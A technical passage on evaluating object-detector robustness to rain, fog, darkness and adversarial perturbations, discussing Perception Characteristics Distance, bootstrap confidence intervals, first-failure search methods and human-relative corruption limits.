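Distance is a convenient scale for a driving system because the drop level is then a range in metres. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, define the farthest distance at which a detector's output is good enough with a stated probability. Their method, published at the CVPR conference in 2026, has four steps:

1. In each frame, take the detector's most confident box for the target class, and multiply its IoU with the true box by its confidence. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.7 has a quality of 0.56.
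2. Plot quality against distance, and fit a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces. The curve gives the mean quality μ at each distance.
3. Find the distances at which the scatter around the curve changes, called variance change points. They divide the range into segments, each with its own standard deviation σ.
4. Treat quality at each distance as normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and calculate the probability that it exceeds the required quality.

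In symbols, the Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is

PCD = max { x : P(y > y_thres) > p_thres },

where x is distance, y is quality, y_thres is the required quality and p_thres is the required probability.

Suppose a tester requires quality to exceed 0.5 with a probability of at least 80%. At 50 metres, the mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the probability is 93%. At 70 metres, the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the probability is 75%. A test of the mean alone would pass the detector at both distances, but the detector fails the 80% requirement at 70 metres. If the probability falls steadily with distance, the PCD lies between 50 and 70 metres.

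When p_thres is exactly 0.5, scatter has no effect on the PCD, because a normal distribution is symmetric and the PCD is the last distance at which the mean exceeds y_thres. When p_thres is lower, more scatter can lengthen the PCD. For example, if the mean is 0.40 and y_thres is 0.5, the probability of exceeding y_thres is 16% with a standard deviation of 0.10 and 31% with a standard deviation of 0.20, so only the detector with the larger standard deviation passes when p_thres is 0.3.

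Jiang and colleagues suggest setting both thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3 for emergency braking, where early detection matters more than precise detection. A low y_thres with a high p_thres seems to suit that aim better, since it requires a rough but reliable detection.

The formula also takes the farthest distance that passes, even if the detector fails somewhere closer. If the probability is high enough up to 60 metres, too low from 60 to 70, and high enough again up to 75, the PCD is 75 metres, although a cautious tester would report 60.

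Finding the change points takes a fair amount of data. The procedure tests for one change in variance, splits the data there and repeats the test on both parts. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the test detected a change only when variance grew about threefold, and the number of detected changes was close to the true number when there were fewer than four. On real images, the procedure found four or five changes for several detectors, which is above the range where it performed best in simulation.

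#### SensorRainFall

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SensorRainFall, a dataset of 1,231 frames recorded from a moving car on a test track in Virginia, where towers beside the track produce artificial rain. The targets are a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian, about 4 to 250 metres away, in four conditions: clear daylight, rainy daylight, rainy night, and rainy night under streetlights. The researchers drew the true boxes by hand and measured the distances with satellite positioning.

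The design comes fairly close to a shared scene, because the road and the targets stay the same. The dummy wore its plastic rain poncho in dry weather too, because the poncho made it easier to see, and that effect would otherwise have been confused with the effect of rain. But the data include no dry night, so they can be used to measure the effect of rain by day and of darkness in the rain, but not of darkness alone.

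The strength of the rain is less clear. The main text of *Perception Characteristics Distance* gives 64 millimetres per hour for all the rainy conditions, but its supplement gives two nominal rates, 20 and 40 millimetres per hour.

The table shows the average PCD over many settings of the two thresholds, called aPCD, for the car. All values are in metres:

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night, streetlights | Rainy night |
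|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 34.3 | 29.6 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 32.2 | 23.8 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 37.1 | 21.5 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 34.3 | 37.3 |

Deformable DETR had the longest distance on a clear day and GLIP the shortest, but they swapped places on a rainy night. Rain alone cut Deformable DETR's distance by 45% and Grounding DINO's by 7%. The detectors are from 2020 to 2023, and nobody retrained them on this track, so the table is better evidence of how unevenly conditions affect detectors than of what current ones can do.

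Distances for the dummy pedestrian were much shorter. GLIP did best, at 27.4 metres on a clear day and 24.2 metres on a rainy night. Streetlights shortened the distance for all five detectors, to 13.6 metres for GLIP, whereas they had lengthened it for four of the five when the target was the car.

aPCD and AP sometimes rank detectors differently. On a rainy night, DyHead had the higher AP for the car at an IoU of 0.5 (0.362 against 0.288), but GLIP had the longer aPCD. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to GLIP's higher and steadier quality scores and see it as an advantage of their measure. But part of GLIP's lead in aPCD may come from how the two detectors use the confidence scale, because a detector that gives higher confidence to equally good boxes gets a longer distance without finding the car more often. To compare detectors, a tester could apply the same method to whether each one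 finds the car at its operating point.

Distances also make it easier to compare conditions recorded on different drives. The dummy was on average 108 metres away in clear daylight and 153 metres away in rainy daylight, so an AP over all frames mixes the effect of rain with that of distance. Plotting quality against distance separates the two if each condition has enough frames at each distance.

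These results have no confidence intervals. If the car had made ten approaches per condition, a tester could see how much the PCD varies from one approach to the next.

### How precise is a drop level?

A drop level is an estimate, and another set of scenes would give a somewhat different one. The bootstrap estimates this variation by drawing new samples from the scenes the tester already has. Suppose the 400 pedestrians in the darkness example stand in 100 scenes, four to a scene:

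1. Draw 100 scenes at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include every pedestrian in each drawn scene, at all six levels.
3. Recalculate the recall at each level and then the drop level.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval.

The tester draws whole scenes rather than single pedestrians because results within a scene are correlated. *RipBench*, which has 9,559 test frames, likewise draws whole videos rather than individual frames.

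The tester also has to draw all of a scene's levels together. *SPARC* (2026), which tests systems that match images with text, includes every corrupted version of a source image whenever it draws that image. If the tester drew scenes separately for 2 stops and 3 stops, one level could get unusually easy scenes and the other unusually hard ones.

A standard approximation gives an interval of about 2.25 to 2.55 stops for the level at which recall falls to the required 0.70, if results for the 400 pedestrians are independent and everyone found at 3 stops is also found at 2. If results within a scene have a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens to about 2.2 to 2.6 stops. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about the curve's shape between 2 and 3 stops. Assuming a different shape moved the estimate from 2.4 to 2.5.

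The fourth step uses the percentile bootstrap, one of several ways to calculate an interval from the repeated draws. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared it with an older variant, the basic bootstrap, and found that the older one almost always did worse, meaning that its intervals contained the true value less often. The comparison covers classification and segmentation scores, not drop levels, but it's a reasonable basis for choosing the percentile method.

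Some draws may produce a curve that never falls below the criterion. The tester should record these as "beyond the last level" and keep them in the count. Leaving them out would remove the best results and bias the drop level downwards.

#### Showing that a requirement is met

Recall probably falls to 0.70 at the estimated 2.4 stops, but the true recall there could easily be a little lower. An operator who needs reasonable assurance should use the lower end of the interval for recall. At 2 stops, the interval is 0.76 to 0.84 if pedestrians are treated as unrelated, so the test supports the claim that the detector meets the requirement. At 2.4 stops, the interval would extend about 0.045 either side of 0.70, and the claim would be only slightly more likely to be true than false.

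#### Comparing two detectors

When two detectors are tested on the same scenes, the tester should calculate both drop levels in every draw and take the difference. *CGOcc* (2026) uses this method for models that map the space around a car. It makes 1,000 draws from 150 driving scenes and uses the same drawn scenes for every model. A draw with many difficult scenes lowers both results, so much of that variation cancels out in the difference. Two detectors can therefore differ clearly even when their intervals overlap.

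The same draw can also be used at every point on a curve. *Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve* (2026) compares two versions of a system at a series of IoU thresholds and, in each repetition, uses one draw for all thresholds. Doing the same for a response curve shows whether one detector is better at every level or only in some range.

#### Testing many levels

Each test at the 5% standard has a 5% chance of showing a loss where there is none. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A benchmark with many factors and detectors can involve hundreds of tests.

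Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The tester sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Controlling the false discovery rate is a looser standard that limits the expected share of false alarms among reported losses. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* used this standard across 3,090 tests. The looser standard suits a broad search for harmful conditions, but Holm's correction is better when a single false alarm would give a wrong drop level.

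There's also a simple method for levels with a natural order. The tester starts at the darkest level and moves to brighter ones, testing each against full light at the 5% standard, and stops at the first level without a clear loss. In the example, there is a clear loss at 5, 4, 3 and 2 stops but not at 1, so 2 stops is the smallest reduction in light with a clear loss. No further correction is needed if the tester fixed the order before seeing the results.

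### When five levels are too few

In *COD10K-C*, Sayem (2026) tested models that find camouflaged animals and other hidden objects. The models mark the object's pixels instead of drawing a box, so the score is Dice, twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas. The benchmark applies eight corruptions at five levels to 2,026 images. For motion blur, the levels are 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 pixels long.

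As motion blur increases, the scores of PFNet and ZoomNet fall in nearly equal steps. PFNet scored 0.681 on clean images and 0.625, 0.575, 0.529, 0.482 and 0.439 at levels 1 to 5. Its fall from level 3 to 4 was 0.047, almost the same as the falls on either side. ZoomNet scored 0.580, 0.521, 0.462 and 0.410 at levels 2 to 5. These scores don't support Sayem's report that both models drop sharply between levels 3 and 4 of blur, which Sayem suggests is due to a threshold where texture stops being useful. Gaussian blur might still have such a threshold, but its published scores are averaged over all five levels, so they can't be used to check.

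The drop level under motion blur therefore has to be defined by a required score. If the required Dice score is 0.50, both models fall below it between levels 3 and 4, so the levels alone can't show which model drops first. Linear interpolation puts the crossing at 8.2 pixels for PFNet and 7.7 for ZoomNet, but this assumes that Dice falls evenly between 7 and 9 pixels. A test at 8 pixels would check that assumption.

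Other criteria are never met on this scale. PFNet's score never fell to 0.34, half its clean score, so the result is "more than 11 pixels". Sayem also found that the strongest fog lowered every model's Dice score by less than 3 points out of 100, so the fog levels stop well before any serious loss. Extending a fitted curve beyond the last level would give a number that no measurement supports.

An extra level near the estimated drop narrows the interval. In the darkness example, the tester can add one at 2.5 stops. If the detector finds 284 of the 400 pedestrians there, recall is 0.71, and the crossing must lie between 2.5 and 3 stops. A straight line over this shorter interval puts it at

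2.5 + 0.5 × (0.71 − 0.70) / (0.71 − 0.55) = 2.53 stops.

This agrees with the logistic curve and replaces the earlier estimate of 2.4. But a recall of 0.71 from 400 pedestrians has a margin of error of about ±0.045, so the true crossing could be slightly below 2.5 stops.

Adding levels stops helping when the change in recall from one level to the next is smaller than the sampling error. Between 2 and 3 stops, recall falls by about 0.03 for every eighth of a stop, which is less than the margin of error at each level. At that spacing, adding new scenes helps more than adding levels. A level picked after seeing the results should be measured again on new scenes, as should the worst condition in a summary.

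These estimates are all averages over pedestrians. At 2.5 stops, the detector already misses some people it found easily in full light, but it still finds others at 4 stops. The average curve doesn't show which pedestrians are in each group.

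## At which level does detection fail in a single image?

A recall of 0.71 at 2.5 stops doesn't show whether a particular pedestrian disappears after 1 stop or after 4. To find out, a tester can take one image, strengthen the condition until the detector's output changes, and record the strength. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) average this strength over many images and call the result the average first failure coefficient (AFFC).

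### The definition and the search

Let M(x) be the detector's output on an unaltered image x, and let φ(x, i) be the same image after software has added a condition such as fog at strength i, from 0 to 1. The first failure coefficient of the image is

FFC(x) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) differs from M(x) }.

Two outputs agree if they have the same class and their boxes overlap by more than a set tolerance. The search works as follows:

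1. Run the detector on the unaltered image and store the class and box.
2. Add fog at a strength of 2.5% and run the detector again.
3. If the two outputs agree, raise the strength by another 2.5% and repeat.
4. At the first disagreement, stop and record the strength.
5. If the outputs still agree at 100%, record 100%.

The AFFC is the mean of the recorded strengths. (The algorithm as printed adds up step numbers instead of strengths, so anyone who copies it has to multiply the result by 0.025.)

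Pettersen and Zhu ran this search on 60 dashcam images and 40 images from COCO. They used Automold, an open-source library of weather and lighting effects for road images. The table gives the AFFC for each condition, with the standard deviation across images in brackets. Detectron2 is a software library that offers several detectors, but Pettersen and Zhu use the name for one of their four models.

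| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.700 (0.184) | 0.611 (0.275) | 0.590 (0.261) | 0.542 (0.251) |
| Rain | 0.621 (0.204) | 0.402 (0.239) | 0.394 (0.259) | 0.404 (0.209) |
| Snow | 0.365 (0.178) | 0.151 (0.177) | 0.193 (0.233) | 0.125 (0.201) |
| Shadow | 0.512 (0.038) | 0.195 (0.211) | 0.202 (0.253) | 0.104 (0.160) |
| Sun flare | 0.844 (0.136) | 0.527 (0.255) | 0.504 (0.293) | 0.545 (0.367) |
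| Brightening | 1.000 (0.000) | 0.250 (0.287) | 0.240 (0.315) | 0.165 (0.278) |
| Darkening | 0.988 (0.015) | 0.905 (0.242) | 0.886 (0.244) | 0.885 (0.275) |
| Overall | 71.9% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 39.6% |

Faster R-CNN's lead is large, but the gap between the two YOLO versions is too small to show that the newer one is more robust. In fog, their averages differ by 0.021, while each average has a standard error of about 0.027. Comparing the two models image by image might measure the difference more precisely, because both were tested on the same images.

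In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu used the AFFC to follow the retraining of a racing car's cone detector. Training on simulated weather raised the detector's overall score from 83.9% to 89.6%, and two further rounds did not improve it. In snow, all the retrained versions generally did worse than the original. The retraining also added images of orange cones, so the simulated weather may not account for the whole gain.

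### What counts as a failure

The search compares the detector's output with the detector's earlier output. This saves the work of drawing true boxes, but the score can be misleading if the earlier output was wrong. Suppose a detector labels a letterbox as a pedestrian in clear air. If fog removes the false box, the search records a failure, although the output has improved. The image gets a perfect score if the detector still draws the false box in the thickest fog.

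Something similar happens in models that answer questions about images. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that stronger corruption did more damage to originally correct answers but moved some originally wrong ones towards the right answer. It attributes these apparent improvements to unstable predictions rather than real correction.

If the true boxes are known, a tester can instead record the first strength at which no accepted box matches a given pedestrian. Pedestrians missed in clear air should count as strength zero. Suppose detector A finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in clear air and loses them at an average strength of 0.5, while B finds only the 30 largest and loses them at an average of 0.8. B looks better if each average covers only the pedestrians that detector found, but counting the missed ones as zero gives 0.45 for A and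 0.24 for B.

Pettersen and Zhu also kept only the best-recognised object in each image, which they say may have caused errors. In a street with a bus and ten pedestrians, that object is probably the bus, so the score doesn't depend on the pedestrians. The search can also stop too early. If light fog lowers the bus's confidence from 0.95 to 0.90 while a car stays at 0.92, the best-recognised object changes from the bus to the car, and the search records a failure although the detector still finds both. Following each true object separately solves both problems.

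The tester should also record which kind of failure came first, because a wrong class may matter less to a braking system than a missed car. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) searched for small image changes that made a laptop-refurbishing robot's detector fail. On average, it found about 7.2 misclassifications per image, but fewer than one missed object and fewer than one misplaced box. A second, more robust model had a more even mix of failures.

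### Jumps in the software

A first failure at 30% means 30% on Automold's scale, which Pettersen and Zhu say needs calibration against measured visibility or rainfall before anyone can use the thresholds in practice. The scale also has jumps. Every model's average confidence dropped sharply between 0% and 2.5% snow, then gradually recovered. In rain, average confidence fell suddenly at about 40% and again at about 60%. Pettersen and Zhu attribute the drops to the software because they occurred in all the models at the same strengths.

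The code supports this explanation for snow. Saxena, who wrote Automold, describes a snow effect that multiplies the lightness of every pixel below a threshold by 2.5. In a copy of the code on Tencent Cloud, the threshold is 85 + 127.5 × strength, with lightness measured from 0 to 255. At a strength of 2.5%, the threshold is 88, so a pixel with lightness 80 jumps to 200 and becomes much lighter than a pixel that stays at 90. At 10%, the threshold is 98, the second pixel jumps to 225, and the original order returns. This may be why confidence recovers. If Pettersen and Zhu used the same version, the low snow scores of three of their models may largely reflect the first step of the snow strength scale.

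The copy also lists three kinds of rain (drizzle, heavy and torrential). The two sudden drops may occur where the scale switches from one kind to the next, but this is a guess. Another jump may explain Faster R-CNN's result for shadow, which has a standard deviation of only 0.038, or one and a half steps. That is very little variation for 100 different photographs.

Randomness can also bias the score. Saxena's code places rain streaks, patches of fog and shadows at random. If it draws new positions at every strength, a shadow may cover a car at 30% and miss it at 32.5%. Each extra level then adds another chance that the detector fails because of random placement, and the search keeps the earliest failure.

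Suppose a shadow has the same 5% chance of hiding the car at each level. The same detector then has an AFFC of 0.80 with 10 levels, 0.44 with 40, and 0.20 with 100. Pettersen and Zhu suggest steps of 1% for a more accurate result, but finer steps help only if the random positions stay fixed from level to level.

### Why the average is not a safe limit

Suppose a detector fails at strengths of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 on three images and never fails on two others. The search records the last two as 1, so the AFFC is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.7 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.64, but the detector has already failed on two of the five images by a strength of 0.3.

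Faster R-CNN first fails in fog at an average strength of 0.70, which Pettersen and Zhu take to mean that relying on the model above 70% is dangerous. But lower strengths aren't necessarily safe. If first failures followed a bell curve, half the images would have failed by 0.70 and about 16% by 0.52, one standard deviation below the average.

Pettersen and Zhu suggest combining the average with the standard deviation, but a bell curve often fits the results poorly. Under brightening, Detectron2 has an average of 0.165 and a standard deviation of 0.278, so one standard deviation below the average is less than zero. Such figures are typical when detection fails almost immediately in most images and much later in a few.

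The whole distribution is more informative. A tester can plot the share of images that have not yet failed at each strength, and the AFFC equals the area under this curve. For the five images:

| Range of strength | Width | Share not yet failed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

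The areas add up to 0.64. The AFFC therefore depends on where the scale ends, a weakness that RichardWebster and colleagues described for the area under a response curve. An image on which the detector never fails within the scale counts as 1, whether the detector would fail in slightly thicker fog or only in fog ten times as thick. An image on which it first fails at exactly 100% also counts as 1, so the number of images on which it never failed should appear beside the average.

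A low percentile suits a safety limit better than an average does. The 10th percentile, for example, is the strength by which the detector has failed on 10% of the images. Suppose detector A fails at 0.60 on all of 100 images, while B fails at 0.15 on 20 of them and at 0.75 on the other 80. B has the higher average, 0.63, but its 10th percentile is 0.15, compared with 0.60 for A. The value recorded for images on which the detector never fails doesn't affect a low percentile unless the detector survives on nearly all the images.

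Estimating low percentiles precisely takes many images. With 100 independent images, a 95% confidence interval for the 10th percentile runs from the 5th lowest to the 17th lowest strength at which detection first fails. Even if none of the 100 fails below some strength, up to about 3% of similar images might. Showing that fewer than 1% fail below that strength takes about 300 images with no such failures.

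Pettersen and Zhu suspect that object size, distance, background and the angle of the light explain much of the variation between images. If distance explains much of it, separate percentiles for near and far pedestrians would be more useful than a single percentile for both.

### Binary search and monotonic failure

The step-by-step method is a linear search, which runs the detector up to 40 times on the altered versions of an image. A binary search needs at most six runs because each run rules out about half of the remaining strengths. Suppose the detector fails from 30% upwards:

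1. Test 50%. The detector fails, so the first failure is at 50% or below.
2. Test 25%. It succeeds, so the first failure is above 25%.
3. Test 37.5%. It fails.
4. Test 30%. It fails.
5. Test 27.5%. It succeeds, so the first failure is at 30%.

Binary search works only if failure is monotonic, meaning that once a detector fails at one strength, it also fails at every greater strength. Suppose instead that it fails from 30% to 35%, recovers, and fails again from 77.5% upwards. The search finds successes at 50% and 75% and failures at 87.5%, 80% and 77.5%, so it returns 77.5% without testing anything near 30%. This kind of error always places the first failure too high, which is dangerous because it makes the detector look more robust than it is.

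Pettersen and Zhu say it's unclear whether detectors fail monotonically. Their algorithm can't be used to test this because it stops at the first failure and would miss any later recovery. But they plotted confidence over the whole range of strengths, so they probably already have the outputs needed to check.

A steadily falling average, like most of those in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, doesn't settle it either, because single images can still recover. The following invented results are for four images with one pedestrian each:

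| Strength | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | found | missed | found | missed | missed |
| Image B | found | found | missed | found | missed |
| Image C | found | found | found | missed | missed |
| Image D | found | found | found | found | found |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Share not yet failed | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Recall never rises, although the detector recovers on images A and B. The last two rows differ only if the detector recovers on some images.

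There is more evidence that detections come and go between nearly identical images:

- *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018) ran YOLO on images taken one second apart. While one person was in view at a café, YOLO reported zero, one or two people.
- *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) filmed motionless models without video compression or flickering light. The number of objects that an EfficientDet detector found still fluctuated by up to 14%.
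- *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) pasted an elephant at various places in a photograph of a living room. Faster R-CNN sometimes missed it and sometimes gave it another class, such as "chair". Other objects that the elephant didn't overlap could also change class or disappear.

None of these experiments strengthened a condition step by step, but they suggest that short reversals are likely where an object's confidence is close to the threshold. For example, at a threshold of 0.5, confidences of 0.51, 0.49 and 0.52 at successive strengths would produce a failure and then a recovery. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) argues for measuring this kind of consistency separately from accuracy.

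Longer reversals can come from the severity scale, as the snow effect suggests, and they are large enough to show in some averages. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested nine models that take images and text, and found that a blur imitating frosted glass did the most harm at its lowest severity and the least at its highest.

The method of limits, which psychophysicists use to measure thresholds in people, also suits this problem. The experimenter changes a stimulus steadily until the viewer's response changes, and often does so in both directions (*A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research*, 2020). A tester can likewise search upwards for the first failure and downwards from 100% for the last success. If failure is monotonic, the last success is one step below the first failure. If the last success is above the first failure, detection failed and then recovered, and the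 first failure is the cautious limit.

It makes sense to run every level on a sample of images before choosing a search. If reversals are absent or very rare in the sample, binary search is a reasonable way to save time on the rest. Otherwise, the tester can run every fourth level in order, then run the three levels below the first failure. This takes at most 13 runs and catches any failure that lasts for at least four consecutive levels, but it can miss shorter ones. The time saved may not matter much, since Pettersen and Zhu's experiments on 57,400 altered images took less than 11 hours on a desktop computer.

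### The smallest successful perturbation

The AFFC is modelled on a measure of robustness to attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, defined the robustness of a classifier k at an image x as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ such that k(x + r) ≠ k(x).

Here r is a change to the pixels and ‖r‖₂ is its L2 size. They divide Δ(x) by the size of the image and average the result over many images. This definition also compares the model's new output with its earlier output, so a change that corrects a wrong label counts as a successful attack.

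Fog and adversarial attacks differ mainly in how many versions of the image there are to test at a given strength. Pettersen and Zhu's search tests one foggy version at each strength, and 40 tests cover the whole scale. An attacker can change the pixels in any direction, so no search can try every version.

The DeepFool algorithm approximates the classifier's score near the current image as a linear function f, which is positive for one label and negative for the other. The shortest distance to the boundary is then |f| / ‖w‖₂, where w is the gradient of f. If f is 10 and the gradient has length 5, the boundary is 2 units away. The algorithm moves the image there, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two labels, it moves toward the nearest boundary at each step.

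Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this greedy search may not find the smallest change, so its result is an upper limit on Δ(x). For the classifier GoogLeNet, the average change was 0.0019 of the image's size with DeepFool and 0.047 with an older one-step attack, about 25 times as much. Part of the gap arises because they ran the one-step attack at a single strength chosen to fool 90% of the images, whereas DeepFool found a separate change for each image. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) introduced a family of attacks with a better trade-off between computation and accuracy in finding the smallest change.

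Binary search is easier to justify for attack budgets than for fog, because an attack that can succeed at one budget can also succeed at every larger one. In practice, a weak attack algorithm may fail to find a successful pattern at the larger budget, and the binary search would then return the wrong threshold. Scaling up a pattern that succeeded at a smaller budget isn't guaranteed to work, because the stronger pattern may bring the original label back.

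The advice on percentiles applies here too. The attack success rate at a given budget is the share of images whose smallest successful perturbation fits within that budget. The average, however, can hide a group of images in which a tiny change makes detection fail.

Some searches combine features of both measures. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) looks for disturbances that make a self-driving car's perception fail. Its method, PAST, favours small and likely disturbances. In one experiment, PAST removed points from the car's sensor data over several time steps and caused a failure by removing significantly fewer points than a baseline method. In simulated bad weather, this kind of search can find failures that a fixed series of fog levels would miss. But because it selects disturbances by their effect on the system under test, the strength at which it finds a failure describes an unfavourable case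 of bad weather, not an average one.

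## Can a level of fog be compared with a level of attack?

Fog at severity 3 is a setting in a program, while an attack budget of 4/255 limits how far each pixel value can move, so the two share no unit. Plotting both on an axis marked "level 1 to 5" doesn't make them comparable, because the tester chose which strength gets which number. A detector's performance might drop at fog level 3 and at an attack budget of 2/255. If the five attack levels are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, in units of 1/255, the attack drop comes at level 2, before the fog drop. If they are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, it comes at level 4, after the fog drop.

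Comparing a level of fog with a level of attack requires a scale defined independently of both. Four candidates are how much people can still see, the perceptual distance between images, the loss of detector performance, and how likely each level is in operation. These work fairly well for comparing fog with darkness, but all four have problems when applied to attacks.

### What people can still see

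A detector that takes over a human task should at least handle the images that people can handle. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this idea into requirements that a program can check.

They first needed a measure of how much an alteration changes an image. The software setting won't do, because brightening a bright photograph makes objects harder to see and brightening a dark one can reveal them. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, and defined the visual change as

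Δv = 1 − VIF.

A value of 0 means no loss of quality, and 1 means that none of the original information is left. (They also set Δv to 0 when people can't see the alteration or when it improves the image.)

Next, the researchers asked about 2,000 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label photographs "car" or "not car" after seeing each one for 200 milliseconds. For each of eight alterations, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs, and five people judged every image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

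The researchers then sorted the altered images by visual change and looked for two limits. The accuracy limit is the visual change at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. The consistency limit is the visual change at which people began to give a different answer from the one given for the original significantly more often than under the smallest changes.

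| Alteration | Accuracy limit | Consistency limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift of the colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.80 and 0.86 for brightness. Under changes in contrast, people began to change their answers long before their accuracy fell, probably because some of the new answers corrected earlier mistakes.

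Each limit leads to a requirement. For the first, a model's accuracy on images altered by up to the accuracy limit must be at least as high as its accuracy on the originals:

m(altered images with Δv ≤ accuracy limit) ≥ m(originals),

where m is the performance measure. For the second, the model must keep its original answer as often within the consistency limit as it does under the smallest changes. The second requirement needs no true labels, so a tester can check it on unlabelled photographs from the place where the system will run.

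None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met either requirement with 95% confidence. The shortfalls ranged from tiny to considerable. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 0.9953 to 0.9908 under Gaussian noise, while that of another model, RLAT, fell from 0.9936 to 0.9133 under changes in contrast.

The test is also very strict because it requires 95% confidence that accuracy did not fall at all. A model whose true accuracy stayed the same would fail about 19 times in 20. A tester could instead set a tolerance for lost accuracy in advance. With a tolerance of 0.02, ResNet-50 would pass under noise, since its estimated loss is 0.0045 and the upper confidence limit is about 0.015.

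Hu and colleagues say their definitions also suit detectors, with average precision as m, but their experiments cover only classification. For a detector, people would have to mark where the pedestrians are, which is harder than answering yes or no about a car. The limits also differ between image collections. On the tiny images of CIFAR-10, the accuracy limit for JPEG compression was 0.60 instead of 0.94.

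Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the experiments to 14 corruptions, 16 categories and 7,718 participants. Instead of looking for a limit, they plotted accuracy against Δv from 0 to 1, for people and for each model, and compared the curves:

human-relative robustness = 1 − (area by which people lead the model) / (area under the human curve).

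If the area under the human curve is 0.80 and the area by which people lead the model is 0.20, the score is 0.75. A model can't make up for falling behind in thick frost by beating people in thin frost, because the score counts only the conditions where people do better.

No model matched people over the whole range. Some corruptions, such as the different types of noise, affected people about equally but models differently. Two types of noise that look equally bad to a tester may therefore not be equally hard for a detector.

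#### Using the human limit as a ruler

Every scale could end at the human limit, with each drop level given as a share of that limit. But the share depends on the unit, because the human limit fixes only the ends of the scale, not the spacing between them. Suppose people stop finding pedestrians in fog at an optical depth of 3, and the detector's drop level is 1.5. The detector then copes with half of the human range. If we measure the same fog by light lost, the drop level is 78% and the human limit is 95%, so the detector copes with 82% of the human range.

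The same ImageNet-C level isn't equally hard for people under every corruption. Hu and colleagues found that at level 5, the highest, its brightness images go beyond the human limit, while its noise, defocus blur and frost images stay within it.

Attacks are hard to grade by their effect on human recognition. A change of 1/255, 4/255 or 8/255 almost certainly has no effect on whether people recognise a pedestrian, so most of the budgets that matter to a detector sit close to zero on the human scale. One could look for the budget at which people begin to fail, but that depends on the pattern. Patterns optimised against the detector aren't the ones that confuse people most, and an attacker who wanted to hide a pedestrian from people would blend the coat into the wall.

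VIF also offers no obvious way to measure an adversarial patch. It suits alterations that weaken the image or add noise to it, but a patch replaces part of the pedestrian with something else. Shen and colleagues limit their method to pixel-level corruption.

The human limit does provide a requirement that covers both causes. If people can still find the pedestrian, the detector should too, whether the image contains fog or an optimised pattern. A detector can fail this requirement under both fog and attack without anyone having to decide which failure came first.

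#### Noticing a change and recognising an object

"Visible" can also mean that people notice the alteration, which takes a much smaller change than making the object unrecognisable. In *Learning to Observe*, Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019) showed 120 people pairs of photographs. One photograph in each pair had a single object made lighter or darker, and participants had to pick the original, with the object outlined so that they knew where to look. On average, they reached 75% correct when the object was darkened by 0.25 stops or lightened by 0.23 stops.

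Dolhasz and colleagues scaled a lightness value that follows human perception, not the amount of light, so these aren't quite photographic stops. For a mid-grey object, the thresholds correspond to about half a stop of light. People would still recognise the object if it lost far more light than that.

An attacker who fears discovery cares whether people notice an alteration, while a safety engineer cares whether they can still recognize the objects in the scene. Even a light haze is a strong alteration by the first measure, because anyone can see that the air isn't clear, but it is mild by the second. Whether fog or an attack ranks as stronger can therefore depend on which question the tester asked the participants.

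### Perceptual distance between images

An approach that takes less work is to use software to measure how far each altered image is from the original, then match fog and attack at equal distance. Winter and colleagues already report LPIPS, one such distance, in their attack benchmark, so a tester could look for the fog setting with the same LPIPS.

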